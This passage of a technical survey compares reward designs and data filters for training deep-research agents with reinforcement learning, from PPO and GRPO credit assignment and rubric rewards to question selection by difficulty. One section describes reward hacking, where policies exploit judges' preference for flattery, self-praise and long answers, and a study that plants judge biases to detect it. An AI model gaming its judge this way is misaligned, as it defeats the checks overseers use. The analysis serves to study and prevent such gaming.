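where R is the final reward and V(s_t) is the reward that PPO's second network predicts at that point. Suppose a report earns 0.6, and the prediction is 0.5 before a useful search and 0.7 after it. The search then gets an advantage of +0.1 and the next step gets −0.1. GRPO would give both steps the same value. StepFun chose PPO partly because the second network can learn to recognize harmful patterns such as repetitive loops.

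The finished agent scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of 101 tasks with 20 to 43 expert-written criteria each. Google's research agent scored 63.69, but its reports cost an estimated 6.65 yuan each, compared with less than 0.50 yuan for StepFun's. The team reports no benchmark score for its agent before reinforcement learning, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

An earlier version of the agent had already scored 57, but human evaluators found that its reports stacked up fragments of information instead of analysing them. A checklist encourages this, since a bare list can contain every required point. When the team prompted the agent to use fewer lists and go deeper, it often stopped writing too early and left points out.

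To fix this, the team changed the training data. A new drafting step turns the agent's search results into connected paragraphs and restricts bulleted lists. A judge then compares each new report with the old one and keeps the new one only if it has more depth and better logic without losing coverage. The team doesn't say whether the stacking came from reinforcement learning or from the example reports, and it describes no change to the reward.

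StepFun also had trouble with model-written criteria when it built its own benchmark. It had Gemini and similar models write them from high-quality reports, but the resulting scores diverged from human impressions, and people had to rewrite much of the text. The criteria used for training also come from a model, and only other models check them.

### Scoring the plan and the searches

It is hard to tell from a single score for the report which part of the work went wrong, so *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extends DR Tulu's evolving criteria to the whole rollout. A Qwen3-8B model learns from about 11,000 SFT examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro to divide its work into four marked stages: plan, research, review and answer. In the plan, the agent writes its own checklist of what the report must contain and avoid. It uses the checklist to decide what to search for and, before writing,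 to check what it has found.

During reinforcement learning, Gemini 3 Flash compares eight rollouts on the same question, writes separate criteria for each stage and gives each stage a score between 0 and 1. The return of stage k combines its own score with those of later stages:

$$G_k = \sum_{j=k}^{4} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

Here R_j is the score of stage j, λ_{k,k} is 1, and the other weights determine how much credit a stage gets for the work that follows it. The algorithm then compares each stage's return with the returns for the same stage in the other rollouts.

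Suppose, with invented weights, that planning and research each get half of the answer's score in addition to their own:

| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan score | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Research score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Answer score | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Plan return | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Research return | 0.65 | 1.15 |

If these were the only two rollouts, rewarding only the answer would discourage everything in A. Stage returns would instead encourage A's plan and discourage its searches.

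An agent that writes its own checklist could make it easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the judge may take ideas from the agents' checklists but never scores a rollout against its own checklist. The judge's instructions also forbid criteria that only check for tags, reward obedience to a bad plan or reward unnecessary work.

The judge might also score a plan highly just because the final report is good. To test for this, Li and colleagues removed the reports from 265 rollouts and had the judge score the earlier stages again. The scores stayed the same on 89.9% of 2,045 criteria, so the reports had little influence on them. The test did not check whether the scores identify good plans.

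RubricEM's agent averaged 49.2 across HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics after SFT, and 55.5 after 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning. DR Tulu gained more, going from 46.0 to 53.6 in 1,900 steps, so RubricEM's higher final score reflects its better start. RubricEM's search tool, which uses Gemini to summarize Google results, probably also helped. Qwen3-8B scored 84.0 on SimpleQA with this tool and no training, while the trained DR Tulu agent scored 80.1 with its own tools.

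Four 600-step runs with the same SFT model, search tool and judge give a fairer comparison. The baseline scored only the answer, as DR Tulu does. One run added stage scores. Another trained the model to write advice based on finished attempts, and the software stored this advice and supplied it on later questions. The last run did both. Each addition improved the average, and the combination improved it most. However, the results appear only as curves based on 100 questions per benchmark. Each run took about eight days on 16 GPUs, so repeating them is expensive.

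Training on reports also raised the average over four short-answer benchmarks from 67.8 to 73.5, with most of the gain on the harder ones. DR Tulu's average on the same benchmarks rose from 44.8 to 49.0 in 1,900 steps.

### Criteria learned from human preferences

In all these recipes, a language model decides what makes a report good. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also draw on human preferences in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, had at least three experts judge each pair, and used GRPO to train a model that writes criteria for a question. The model earns +1 if a judge applying its criteria scores the experts' preferred report higher, and −1 otherwise. A second judge adds a reward for well-designed criteria, and the model loses 1 point for output in the wrong format.

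The researchers then used different criteria to train Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch model to write reports. Before this training, it scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench in their workflow.

| Source of the criteria | Agreement with experts | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed general list | 49% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 43.4 |
| Model imitating GPT-5's criteria | 60% | 43.4 |
| Model trained on human preferences | 66% | 49.3 |

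Human preferences clearly helped, but the gains in the last column are odd. Raising agreement with experts from 49% to 61% added half a point, while the next 5 percentage points added almost 6 points. Either agreement is a poor guide to how well criteria work in training, or one of the runs was unusual.

Lv and colleagues consider 71.4% the practical ceiling for agreement because two experts agreed with each other that often. The true ceiling is probably higher, since the test labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than single opinions. If each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time, two experts will agree on about 71% of pairs, but perfect criteria would match the majority of three on about 92%. The criteria may have much more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues suggest.

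*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats writing the criteria as a research task that requires gathering evidence from outside sources. Training an 8B model on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples gave competitive results on six benchmarks. In one variant, the policy wrote the criteria for its own training. These criteria worked at least as well as the benchmarks' own rubrics, but training became unstable when it continued past a recommended stopping point.

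### Ranking instead of scoring

Noise in a judge's scores can hide small differences between good reports. Suppose two reports deserve 0.80 and 0.78, and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. The worse report then gets the higher score about 39% of the time. GRPO amplifies the problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*ArenaRL* (2026) replaces absolute scores with a tournament. A judge looks at two rollouts on the same question side by side, including the work behind the final outputs, and the one with the higher score wins. In a round robin, every rollout meets every other, and its reward is its share of wins:

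$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i}{N - 1}$$

where N is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, one that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 0.71. A round robin needs 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 120 for a group of 16. *ArenaRL* therefore uses it mainly as a standard for testing cheaper tournament formats. A simple knockout among eight, for instance, needs only seven comparisons but says little about the order of the early losers.

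StepFun's experience with human evaluators supports comparing reports side by side instead of scoring each one. Scores from 0 to 10 varied a lot between evaluators, while scores from 0 to 3 were too coarse to show real differences. Comparisons gave more stable results.

The advantage is less clear for model judges. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 60.3% of Lv and colleagues' test pairs when it scored the reports separately and on 59.9% when it compared them directly. Three other models each did about equally well with both methods. These pairs were hard, since the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question. Direct comparison might still make a judge's verdicts more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to the experts' verdicts.

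A tournament also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If one rollout always wins and another always loses, they get 1 and 0 whether the gap is large or trivial. When all the reports are about equally good, a ranking still produces winners and losers, so it doesn't remove noise from these groups.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

An agent can exploit a rubric by writing text that the judge wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion, or by doing badly on something that no criterion covers.

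Mahmoud and colleagues ran a controlled study to isolate the judge's errors. Their four main runs differed only in the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the outputs again, and its verdict on each criterion had to be unanimous. Both gradings used the same prompts, criteria and weights, so any gap between them must come from the judges. The study did not include research agents, so its error rates may not carry over to long reports with citations.

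The sharp rise in wrongly accepted criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found with a weak judge was therefore a failure of the judge. StepFun's stacked facts are an example of the other problem. If those reports really contained the required points, a stronger judge would have accepted them too. People had to look at whole reports to notice what was missing.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a check for judge errors during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to questions unlike those in training. The gap between their scores stays constant if one judge is consistently stricter. A growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers.

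DeepRubric provides a partial check of this kind. A Qwen model judged its training, while Gemini and GPT models judged the benchmarks, so its gains are unlikely to come only from overfitting to one judge. RubricEM used one Gemini model to write its SFT examples and another Gemini model to judge its training. Its largest lead over DR Tulu, 4.4 points, is on DeepResearch Bench, which also uses a Gemini judge, so some of that lead could come from features that Gemini models tend to score highly.

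*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a judge's preference for flattery, self-praise and long answers among the weaknesses that policies exploit. For instance, a careless judge might believe a report's analysis is comprehensive because the report calls it that. The researchers deliberately plant such biases in a judge to study how the hacking begins and to test a system for detecting it.

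Another defence is to replace the judge with a program where possible. In *Reward Engine* (2026), a recipe for agents that do open-ended tasks with tools, three models draft requirements before seeing any output and revise them after some trial runs. Software then turns each requirement into either an automatic test or a criterion for a judge. For a weekly progress report, for example, a test recalculates the completion rate from the original data. An agent can't influence such a test by praising its own work, but any requirement that none of the three models proposes will still be missing from the reward.

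### Cost and traceability

The recipes differ greatly in how often they call a judge. The table shows the number of calls that produce the rubric score or the ranking, with eight rollouts per question for DR Tulu, RubricEM and ArenaRL. The DR Tulu count assumes five initial and five evolving criteria.

| Recipe | Judge calls per report | What the criteria rest on |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | about 10 | Search results and comparison of rollouts |
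| DeepRubric | about 7 | Stored passages, for factual criteria |
| RubricEM | about 1.1 | Mainly comparison of rollouts |
| Lv and colleagues | 7 to 20 | A model trained on human preferences |
| ArenaRL, round robin | 3.5 | No list of criteria |

RubricEM needs so few calls because the judge marks all criteria for a rollout at once. Li and colleagues estimate that this cut judging costs by 60–70% compared with DR Tulu. But calls don't all take the same amount of compute. RubricEM's judge reads one whole rollout, and ArenaRL's reads two. DeepRubric also needs separate calls to check citations. Lv and colleagues ran their judge on 192 GPUs, six times as many as they used to train the agent, and had already paid for about 17,000 expert judgments.

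DeepRubric's factual criteria are the easiest to check, because anyone can read the passages behind them. The criteria in Lv and colleagues' recipe reflect human preferences as a whole, but a given criterion can't be traced to a particular preference. ArenaRL's win rates are the hardest to audit, because they don't record why a report lost. But a judge comparing whole rollouts can react to a fault that nobody thought to put in a rubric.

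These rewards, like DR Tulu's evolving criteria, deal poorly with a fault that every rollout shares. In a tournament, a shared fault doesn't affect which rollout wins. StepFun's PPO has a similar problem because its value network learns to predict the penalty, which then no longer lowers the advantage. The policy can unlearn such a fault only after some rollout avoids it. This may be why it was sensible for StepFun to fix the stacked facts through the training data, since better examples can show the model a way of writing that it would rarely have tried by itself.

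## Choosing questions by difficulty

A fault that every rollout shares has no effect on GRPO's update, nor does a question that the rollouts all get right or all get wrong. The choice of questions therefore acts as part of the reward. Leaving a question out has the same effect on the policy as giving every answer to it the same reward, and including it twice in a batch doubles its weight.

With a 0/1 reward, a group is informative if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer. The chance of this is 1 minus Bay and Yearick's probability that all rewards in the group are equal:

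| Chance of success p | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

A question the agent gets right 95% of the time is as uninformative as one it gets right 5% of the time. The useful questions lie in between, and the set of useful questions changes as the agent improves during training.

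### Filling the batch

WebDancer's dynamic sampling draws more questions than the batch needs and keeps only the informative groups. Wu and colleagues also relied on it to ignore faulty questions, but it adds little protection for the policy, because a group with only wrong answers already has zero advantages, apart from the effect of any format reward. Dropping such a group mainly frees a place in the batch.

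Dynamic sampling slows training because the software may have to wait for one set of rollouts before it can determine how many more to run. WebSailor's method, DUPO (Duplicating Sampling Policy Optimization), avoids this wait. Before training, it removes questions that the model gets right in all eight attempts. During training, it fills empty places in each batch with copies of informative groups from the same batch. Li and colleagues report that this is about two to three times as fast as dynamic sampling.

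That figure is plausible. If 24 of 64 groups are informative, dynamic sampling has to try about 171 questions, or 2.7 batches' worth, to fill the batch. DUPO stops after 64 and counts each informative group 2.7 times on average. The copies add no new information. On average, they only make up for the uninformative groups, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, and because the copying is random, some questions get more weight than others. Li and colleagues report the speed-up but don't compare the resulting agents, so it is unclear how much faster the agent learns.

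WebSailor-V2 dropped dynamic sampling, again for efficiency, and used larger batches and groups instead. Larger groups are more likely to be informative on hard questions, but they need more rollouts per informative group. At p = 0.05, an informative group of eight takes about 24 rollouts on average, and one of 16 takes about 29. The efficiency gain probably comes from running all the rollouts at once.

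### Replacing mastered questions

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes changing the training questions as the policy changes. At the start, the SFT model attempts every question several times, and the team keeps those it sometimes solves. During training, the software identifies questions that have become too easy. Meanwhile, newer checkpoints attempt questions from the whole original collection, including those the team had left out, and the ones that have become moderately difficult go into a backup pool. After a certain number of steps, or when the reward stops rising, questions from this pool replace the ones that are now too easy.

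A question can then enter training when it becomes useful. If the agent's chance of solving it rises from 1% to 20%, the chance of an informative group of eight attempts rises from 8% to 83%. Questions in a fixed set become less useful as the agent improves. Reflection AI trained its open-weight model Beam partly on questions made with InfoSeek's method. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), these were useful earlier in development but mostly too easy by the end of training.

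Alibaba's team gives no thresholds for "too easy" or "moderately difficult" and doesn't compare its selection with a fixed set of questions. The selected questions also suit only the model used to select them, which the team says is why the 64,000-token model reached the highest reward in its comparison of context limits.

### PokeeResearch's filter

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2026), the revised PokeeResearch paper, Wan, Wang and colleagues filtered their questions once, before training. They began with 12,000 questions from three older datasets and 12,000 harder ones from GenQAv4. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each question and its reference answer, then discarded 62% of the older questions and 39% of the harder ones. One rejected question refers to "the cast member" of a film that has several. Another asks where in Thailand *The Beach*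 was filmed, and its reference answer lists only Koh Phi Phi, although the crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok.

A 62% rejection rate is surprisingly high for such widely used datasets. The datasets may be worse than people assume, or Gemini may have also rejected many sound questions. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how often it rejected sound questions.

The untrained agent then attempted each question 256 times. Questions from GenQAv4 were kept if the agent's success rate was between 2.5% and 10%, and questions from the older datasets were kept if it was between 2.5% and 50%. This left 5,512 questions.

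Training on the filtered set produced far fewer groups without a signal. The agent read more web pages and scored higher in the tests, but the paper shows this gain only as a curve. The filter, the model judge, RLOO and the harder questions together added 8.5 points to the average score. The team tested cleaning and selection by difficulty together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

The filter also took a lot of compute. About 11,900 questions remained after cleaning, so attempting each one 256 times would take about 3 million rollouts, compared with 164,000 for a training run of 320 steps. Such a filter makes sense mainly if many training runs use the filtered questions.

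*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) uses a filter that takes much less compute. A strong model answers each web question 32 times without searching, and the filter keeps the question if the success rate is below 0.3. The success rate indicates how obscure the answer is, but not whether the agent could find it. A question with a wrong reference answer would usually pass the filter, because few answers from memory would match it.

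*QUBRIC* (2026), which trains models with rubric rewards, keeps questions with a success rate of 20–50%. Removing this filter lowered the score on one benchmark by 6.8 points, while the choice of range made less difference. According to *QUBRIC*, questions with very low success rates are disproportionately noisy. Wan and colleagues chose such questions for GenQAv4, so their cleaning step may have been essential.

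### Training on BrowseComp itself

Difficulty may help explain why WebSailor-V2 did much worse after training on BrowseComp's own test questions than after training on synthetic ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions follow a more consistent pattern, which the agent can learn, while the human-written ones are noisier and too few.

Reinforcement learning doesn't show the policy the reference answer, only whether its own answer matched, so the policy learns nothing from a question it never solves. With browsing tools, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 9.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly, compared with 38.9% of the original WebSailor's synthetic questions and 84.4% of WebDancer's.

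Many BrowseComp questions may therefore have produced no training signal. WebSailor-V2's software also adjusted the synthetic questions to the policy during training, which is hard to do with a fixed test set. The result of the comparison may thus reflect selection by difficulty as much as who wrote the questions. Training on synthetic questions with the same success rates as BrowseComp's would help to separate the two effects.

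Even imitating correct rollouts doesn't guarantee a high score on familiar questions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model for ten epochs on 69 correct rollouts from GAIA's development set. The model then scored only 37.4% on the same set.

### Wrong answers that look like difficulty

A question can have a low success rate because it is hard or because its reference answer is wrong. Suppose a company was founded in 1887, but the reference answer is 1878, and 5% of rollouts misread a page and answer 1878. The question then appears hard in a way that is useful for training. About a third of its groups of eight rollouts are informative, and in a typical informative group, training reinforces the one mistaken rollout and discourages the seven correct ones.

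Selecting questions by difficulty can increase the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and only questions with success rates between 2.5% and 10% are selected. If 15 of the faulty questions and 50 of the 950 sound ones fall in that range, the faulty share rises from 5% to 23%.

The best evidence on this comes from coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models looked for tests that reject correct solutions, and a suspected error counted only if the tests, when run, rejected a reasonable alternative solution. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the untrained agent never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

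Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks. But those faulty tasks produced only 4% of the informative groups that came from faulty tasks, so the filter would mostly remove errors that had little effect on the policy. One faulty task that the filter would keep requires a warning message without specifying its wording, but its hidden test accepts only one exact text. In one group of eight rollouts, two reproduced the text and passed, and four others failed only that test.

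The researchers then trained the same 9B model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times each, and tested it on two benchmarks of software repairs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |

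Checking the tasks helped, but filtering them by success rate did not. The gains are small and come from one model, and web questions have different faults from software tests. Still, a filter based only on success rates should miss faulty tasks in both fields.

Beam's developers use a better test for web questions, comparing a strong model with a weak one. They keep a question if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher, or if the weak model never succeeds. When the weak model does better, they suspect that the reference answer is plausible but wrong. In the company example, a stronger model would misread the page less often and so match the wrong date less often.

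As written, the rule also keeps questions that neither model ever solves, which may include many faulty ones. To filter these out separately, the developers collect answers that recur across several rollouts and ask a model to compare each one with the reference answer. They drop the question if the model prefers the recurring answer, or finds that both answers or neither fit.

### Hard questions that disappear

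*HybridResearcher* (2026) discards questions that the agent never solves in preliminary rollouts, describing them as "too hard or unsolvable". Discarding the hard questions along with the unsolvable ones is wasteful, because a question that is too hard now may become useful later. The problem is worse when the filter relies on few attempts. With eight, it would discard about two thirds of the questions that the agent has a 5% chance of solving on each attempt.

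The methods also differ in how long they exclude a question. DUPO's initial filter removes only easy questions, so a hard question dropped from one batch can still be informative the next time it comes up. Tongyi DeepResearch can also use newer checkpoints to recover questions that its first filter excluded. PokeeResearch never returns excluded questions to training, however much its agent improves.

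The coding study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that hard questions are worth keeping if someone has checked them. Never-solved tasks that passed the audit earned an average reward of 7.6% during training and supplied 6.9% of the informative groups. The average reward for faulty never-solved tasks stayed at 0.8%.

### A training reward that is hard to compare

When the questions change during training, the average reward depends on their difficulty as well as the agent's skill. Suppose an agent always solves 40 of its 100 questions and has a 40% chance of solving each of the other 60. Its average reward is 0.64. If the software replaces the 40 mastered questions with new ones that the agent solves 20% of the time, the average drops to 0.32 even though the agent's skill has not changed.

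Dynamic sampling can also hide progress if the software averages rewards only over the groups it keeps. With eight rollouts per group, an agent whose success rate rises from 1% to 5% sees its average reward in those groups rise only from 0.13 to 0.15.

Alibaba's team sees the steady rise in Tongyi DeepResearch's reward as evidence that changing the questions worked. Replacing easy questions with harder ones pushes the reward down, so a rise is a good sign that the agent was improving. But the rise doesn't show that the new questions caused the improvement, because the reward might also rise steadily on a fixed set.

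In the coding study, the training set that excluded tasks that were never solved produced the highest training reward but the smallest average gain on the benchmarks. Regular testing on a fixed set of questions is a better guide than training reward. Zhang and colleagues tested on 100 separate tasks, where the agent trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80.

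## Rewards used as filters on example rollouts

Most projects apply a reward before reinforcement learning starts. Rejection sampling keeps a teacher model's rollout as an SFT example only if it passes set tests. This amounts to a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, because SFT on the surviving rollouts maximizes

$$\sum_i R_i \cdot \log p_i, \qquad R_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

where p_i is the probability that the model in training, the student, assigns to rollout i. Unlike GRPO, this sum has no group average to subtract, so a failed rollout discourages nothing.

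Because filtering doesn't subtract the group's average reward, it also changes how much each question contributes to training. A question with eight right answers out of eight, which GRPO would ignore, contributes eight examples, while a question with one right answer contributes one. Easy questions therefore dominate the training data unless a project limits the number of examples per question.

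Habits the student learns at this stage can persist through reinforcement learning, because GRPO can't remove a habit that all of the policy's rollouts share. For example, a filter for right answers discards every rollout in which the teacher declines to answer because it found nothing. The student then has no examples of declining, and reinforcement learning can encourage it only if it appears in some rollout by chance.

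### What the filters check

Wu and colleagues filtered WebDancer's example rollouts in three stages. They discarded malformed rollouts, then those whose answers GPT-4o judged wrong. Finally, they used rules to remove rollouts with invented content or severe repetition, and a language model to check the rest for redundancy, relevance to the goal and sound reasoning. They also write that they "filter out trajectories with more than two actions", but they probably mean they keep these, since the project aims at longer searches.

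For WebSailor, Li and colleagues kept only rollouts that reached the right answer, used at most 32,000 tokens and made more than five tool calls. They capped the tokens because the student model handles long contexts less well than the teacher, and set a minimum number of tool calls because complex planning usually appears only in longer searches. Just over 2,000 examples were enough for this stage.

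They also replaced the teacher's reasoning, which was so wordy that it could fill the context window. A second model wrote a short new thought for each step from the search so far, the teacher's next action and the result of that action. Because the second model had the result, its thought on the cavalry question might mention Colonel Mason before the search that first turned up his name. A student trained on such thoughts could learn to produce unsupported guesses. Hiding the result from the second model would prevent this.

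DR Tulu's filter is lighter. Shao and colleagues checked the format of GPT-5's rollouts and, for short answers, required either an F1 score above 0.9 or a judge's agreement that the answer matched the reference. A single wrong word makes any answer of up to ten words fail the F1 threshold, so the judge decides most doubtful cases. At this stage, they did not test the quality of reports, which made up about 64% of the examples. A format check can't catch copying, so it would have let through the copied passage in GPT-5's sample report on education. *O-Researcher* (2026), another recipe for report-writing agents, also uses rules to reject rollouts that are too simple.

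### WebLeaper's two measures

Tao and colleagues filter WebLeaper's rollouts by how much of the required information they find and how quickly. If R is the set of required entities, O the set the agent obtained and T the number of steps, the two measures are

$$\text{ISR} = \frac{|R \cap O|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{ISE} = \frac{n}{T}$$

A rollout passes the filter if its Information-Seeking Rate (ISR) is above 0.3 and its Information-Seeking Efficiency (ISE) is above 0.1. The formal definition sets n to the number of required entities, but the filter counts only those the agent found on pages it opened, because search snippets are less precise.

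Suppose a question requires 20 entities. A rollout that finds seven of them on opened pages in 60 steps passes the filter, with an ISR of 0.35 and an ISE of 0.12. A rollout that finds all 20 in 250 steps fails because its ISE is only 0.08. The rollout that passes misses 13 of the 20 entities, although Tao and colleagues describe the rollouts that pass as both accurate and efficient.

They introduced the efficiency measure because a GPT-based agent wasted most of its actions on their questions. The share of actions that found a required entity was most often around 4%. At that rate, a rollout passes only if each productive page yields more than 2.5 required entities on average, so the filter favours questions whose answers appear together in lists or tables.

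The two measures evidently can't distinguish an efficient search from an easy question. Each question in WebLeaper's simplest training set came from a single Wikipedia table, so an agent that opened the right page could score very well on both. When Tao and colleagues combined these examples with 5,000 from WebSailor-V2, the model scored 40.8 on GAIA, compared with 67.7 for the WebSailor-V2 examples alone. The average over five benchmarks fell from 44.1 to 36.4. They attribute the drop to shortcuts that the easy questions encouraged. Questions that combined several tables raised the average to 47.3.

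Tao and colleagues also compared filtering by each measure alone with filtering by both. Using both worked best on GAIA and BrowseComp, while the differences on WideSearch were within normal variation. The comparison doesn't include the usual method of filtering only for correct answers, so it is unclear how much the new measures add to it.

### Right answers without evidence

Filtering rollouts for right answers may matter less than its popularity suggests. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer about 6,000 questions 16 times each, using a fixed collection of 15 million documents. After they removed overlong, malformed and inconclusive rollouts, about 97,000 remained, of which 57% had the right answer. They then fine-tuned the same 30B model on different selections of these rollouts. It scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus when trained only on rollouts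 with right answers, 55.1% when trained only on those with wrong answers, and 54.5% when trained on a mixture.

The rollouts with wrong answers may still have been useful for training. They had passed the other checks, and the final answer is only a tiny part of the text the student imitates. Most of the steps before it may be sound. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 20 failed rollouts by software agents and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes, so it uses a critic model to pick out the steps worth learning from. The failed research rollouts also contained nearly twice as many tool calls as the successful ones (71.7 against 38.4), so they may have offered more practice on hard questions.

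A second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that it matters whether rollouts reach evidence for their answers. Before generating the rollouts, they had expanded the document collection with web pages containing such evidence. When they left these pages out, the rate at which rollouts reached evidence fell from 29.5% to 1.7%, but the teacher's accuracy fell much less, from 56.9% to 43.8%. Some of the evidence may have been in other documents, but many of the teacher's correct answers without the added pages probably came from memory or guessing.

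A filter for right answers would accept all of these rollouts. However, the model trained on rollouts from the collection without the added pages scored only 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 20.8% without this fine-tuning. It may have learned that searching leads nowhere and that it should answer anyway. The size of the drop caused by removing the pages is uncertain, because the 54.8% used for comparison is the score of the main model, which trained on about 55,000 examples, while the experiment without the pages had only about 24,000 rollouts to select from. Still, whether a rollout's searches find evidence seems to matter more than whether its final answer is right.

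One defence is to remove questions that the teacher could answer from memory. *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) drops a question if a strong model answers it without tools. It also drops a question if the model can't answer it when given the source material, which should catch many faulty questions. Even with both filters, an agent can still find half of the evidence and guess the rest.

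Repeated attempts make lucky guesses more likely to pass the filter. *QUEST* (2026) runs each task five times and retries every failed rollout three more times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of a lucky right answer, the chance of at least one would be 23% after five attempts and 64% after 20. The retries involve reflection on the failure, so their real chances will differ. *QUEST* reserves the tasks that the teacher never solves for reinforcement learning, and WebDancer likewise reuses questions that are missing from its SFT data. This keeps hard questions, but the reused set may also contain a disproportionate share of questions with wrong reference answers.

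### Long searches and short ones

WebSailor's minimum-length filter is meant to select hard questions, but it measures the length of the rollout, and a long rollout can come from an easy question handled badly. If the teacher solves a question once with four tool calls and once with 30, many of them unnecessary, the filter drops the direct solution and keeps the longer one.

Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) rely on length even more in *OpenSeeker-v2*. They discard every rollout below an unspecified minimum number of tool calls, and the remaining examples average 64.7 steps, up from 47.0 in the first version. They treat length as a sign of difficulty, which is partly right because hard questions take longer, but in *OpenResearcher* long searches were also more likely to fail.

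*Search More, Think Less* (2026), by contrast, keeps only the shortest correct rollouts when several solve a question. This removes padding but, like search penalties based on the shortest successful rollout, favours lucky guesses. A filter could avoid both padding and lucky guesses by judging a question's difficulty from the typical length of its correct rollouts, then keeping a rollout of about that length that gives evidence for its answer.

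### DR Tulu's training on its own rollouts

Shao and colleagues tested a stricter filter on rollouts from the fine-tuned DR Tulu model. The model attempted prompts from its SFT data two to four times each, and the team fine-tuned it further on only the rollouts whose reports scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision. This improved the model slightly, but after reinforcement learning it did worse on HealthBench and ScholarQA-CS2 than a model that had skipped this step. The team therefore started the final run from the ordinary SFT model.

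Shao and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible reason is that training a model on its own better reports makes the eight reports in a group more alike. The judge's random errors, which GRPO amplifies, would then account for more of the differences between their scores. Measuring how much the reports in a group differ at the start of reinforcement learning would help to test this.

The filter may also have reinforced unsuccessful behaviour. Shao and colleagues tentatively interpret the early fall in DR Tulu's tool calls and output length as the model unlearning such behaviour from SFT, and another round of imitation could have made it harder to unlearn. The citation threshold was also fairly easy to meet, since the SFT model's average citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 was already above 0.6. The filter ignored citation recall, so a report could pass by citing a few safe claims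 and leaving others without a source. The result could also be due to chance, since the comparison seems to rest on one run from each starting point.

### Agents trained on filtered examples alone

Several open projects in 2026 skipped reinforcement learning. The table compares three of them with Alibaba's agents. All the models have about 30 billion parameters. BrowseComp-ZH is the Chinese version of BrowseComp.

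| Agent | Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 | SFT | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| WebSailor-V2 | SFT and reinforcement learning | 35.3 | 44.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Training on agent data, SFT and reinforcement learning | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| OpenResearcher | SFT on about 55,000 examples | 26.3 | not given |
| OpenSeeker | SFT on 11,700 examples | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| OpenSeeker-v2 | SFT on 10,600 examples | 46.0 | 58.1 |

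OpenSeeker-v2 beat Tongyi DeepResearch on both benchmarks, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary to reach that level. It may still help, though, because the two agents differed in other ways. OpenSeeker-v2 came out seven months later and could make 200 tool calls per question, while Tongyi DeepResearch was limited to 128. OpenSeeker-v2's teacher may also have been much stronger than the models available in 2025, and a student can inherit skills that its teacher learned through reinforcement learning. It is unknown how much of the gain over the first version came from the length filter, because Du and colleagues also introduced more complex questions and more tools.

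Comparisons within one project are more informative but still need care. Du and colleagues list WebLeaper at 27.7 on BrowseComp after SFT and 38.8 after reinforcement learning, an apparent gain of 11 points. However, the lower figure matches the score of a run that used a smaller training set and that Tao and colleagues tested on only 200 BrowseComp questions. With the larger set, reinforcement learning added just one point. WebSailor-V2 gained 10.9 points on BrowseComp, starting from a much lower score.

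In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined filtering with preference training for an 8B model. They filtered out rollouts with tool errors, bad formatting, wrong answers or poor overall quality, which left 33,000 examples for SFT. The fine-tuned model then produced several rollouts per task, and a judge scored them. The team paired the two best with the two worst and used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the better rollout in each pair. With DPO, the model also learns from failures, which a filter discards. This step raised the BrowseComp score from 10.6 to 12.8 and the GAIA score from 47.6 to 51.5. WebExplorer-8B, trained using reinforcement learning with live searches, still scored higher on BrowseComp, at 14.6 in the same team's tests.

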